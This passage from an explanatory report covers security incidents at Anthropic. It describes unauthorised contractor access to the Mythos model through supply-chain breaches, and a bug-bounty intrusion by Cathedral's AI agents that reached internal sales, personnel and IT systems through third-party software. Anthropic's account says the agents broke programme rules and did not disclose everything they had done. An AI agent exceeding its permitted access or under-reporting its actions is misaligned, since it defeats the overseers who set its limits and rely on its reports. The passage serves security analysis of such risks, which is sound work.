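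Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks, and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights and reached neither customer data nor the company's core networks. Nothing in the account connects them with North Korea. But they had the kind of job in which a developer knows least about who is doing the work, and they used a model that most of the public couldn't.

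Two other reports describe unauthorised use of Mythos, possibly in the same incident. A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said access took little more than a contractor and a guessed web address. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access to a breach at Mercor, a supplier that handles data from AI developers. Mercor's breach followed one at LiteLLM, a software company that had allegedly relied on false security credentials from another firm. An AI developer may have no contract with companies that far down its supply chain.

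### The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for security flaws. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the US cost-cutting office once led by Elon Musk, had founded Cathedral months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT.

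The two companies describe the intrusion differently. The table draws on Chowdhary and on 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises the *Washington Post*'s reporting.

| Question | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Less than 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
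| What did the agents reach? | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records |
| Did Cathedral behave properly? | It kept access to data to a minimum | It broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done |
| How serious was it? | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security |

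Anthropic says the agents didn't reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its models. An outsider can't check this, but Cathedral sells AI security tools and would have had an obvious reason to announce such access. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that investors already value the start-up at $1.4 billion. Anthropic has an equally obvious interest in making the intrusion look small.

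Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report for the *Post*. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He said every company struggles with outside software that connects to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Neither company has named the software involved. Anthropic switched it off until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

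The case shows that someone can get deep into a developer's business data without getting near its weights. The company's AI secrets may still have been exposed, because the Slack messages discussed advanced models, and RAND lists messages among the places where training methods are found. Neither company has said publicly whether the messages Cathedral saw contained anything a competitor could use.

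A false hire wouldn't need a software flaw to read such messages, because the company would give him a Slack account. He would also be harder to notice, because reading his own team's messages shouldn't trigger an alert. By contrast, Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.
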